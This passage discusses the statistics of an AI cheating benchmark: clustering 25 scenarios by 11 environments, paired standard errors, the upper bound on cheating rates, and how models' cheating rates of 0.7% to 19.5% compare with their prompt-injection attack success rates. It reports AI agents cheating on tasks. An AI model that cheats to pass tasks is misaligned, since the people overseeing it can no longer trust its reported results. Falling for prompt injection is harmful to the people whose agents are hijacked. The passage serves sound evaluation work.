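According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios also share 11 environments, so it may be better to cluster by environment. An environment with three scenarios could alone account for 12 points, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so readers can subtract one model's rate from another's in each environment and calculate a paired standard error from the 11 differences, weighting each environment by its number of scenarios.

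Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest cheating rates, "all between 0.7% and 9.5%". Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% falls inside that range, so the results don't cleanly separate OpenAI and Anthropic from Google.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", since agents get many chances to cheat each day. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to confirm such a rate. Even if a model cheated in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat at least once would be 11%.

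Models rank quite differently on prompt injection than on cheating, so more cheating scenarios wouldn't help a buyer whose main worry is prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists attack success rates on the tracker's prompt-injection test of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well above the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.
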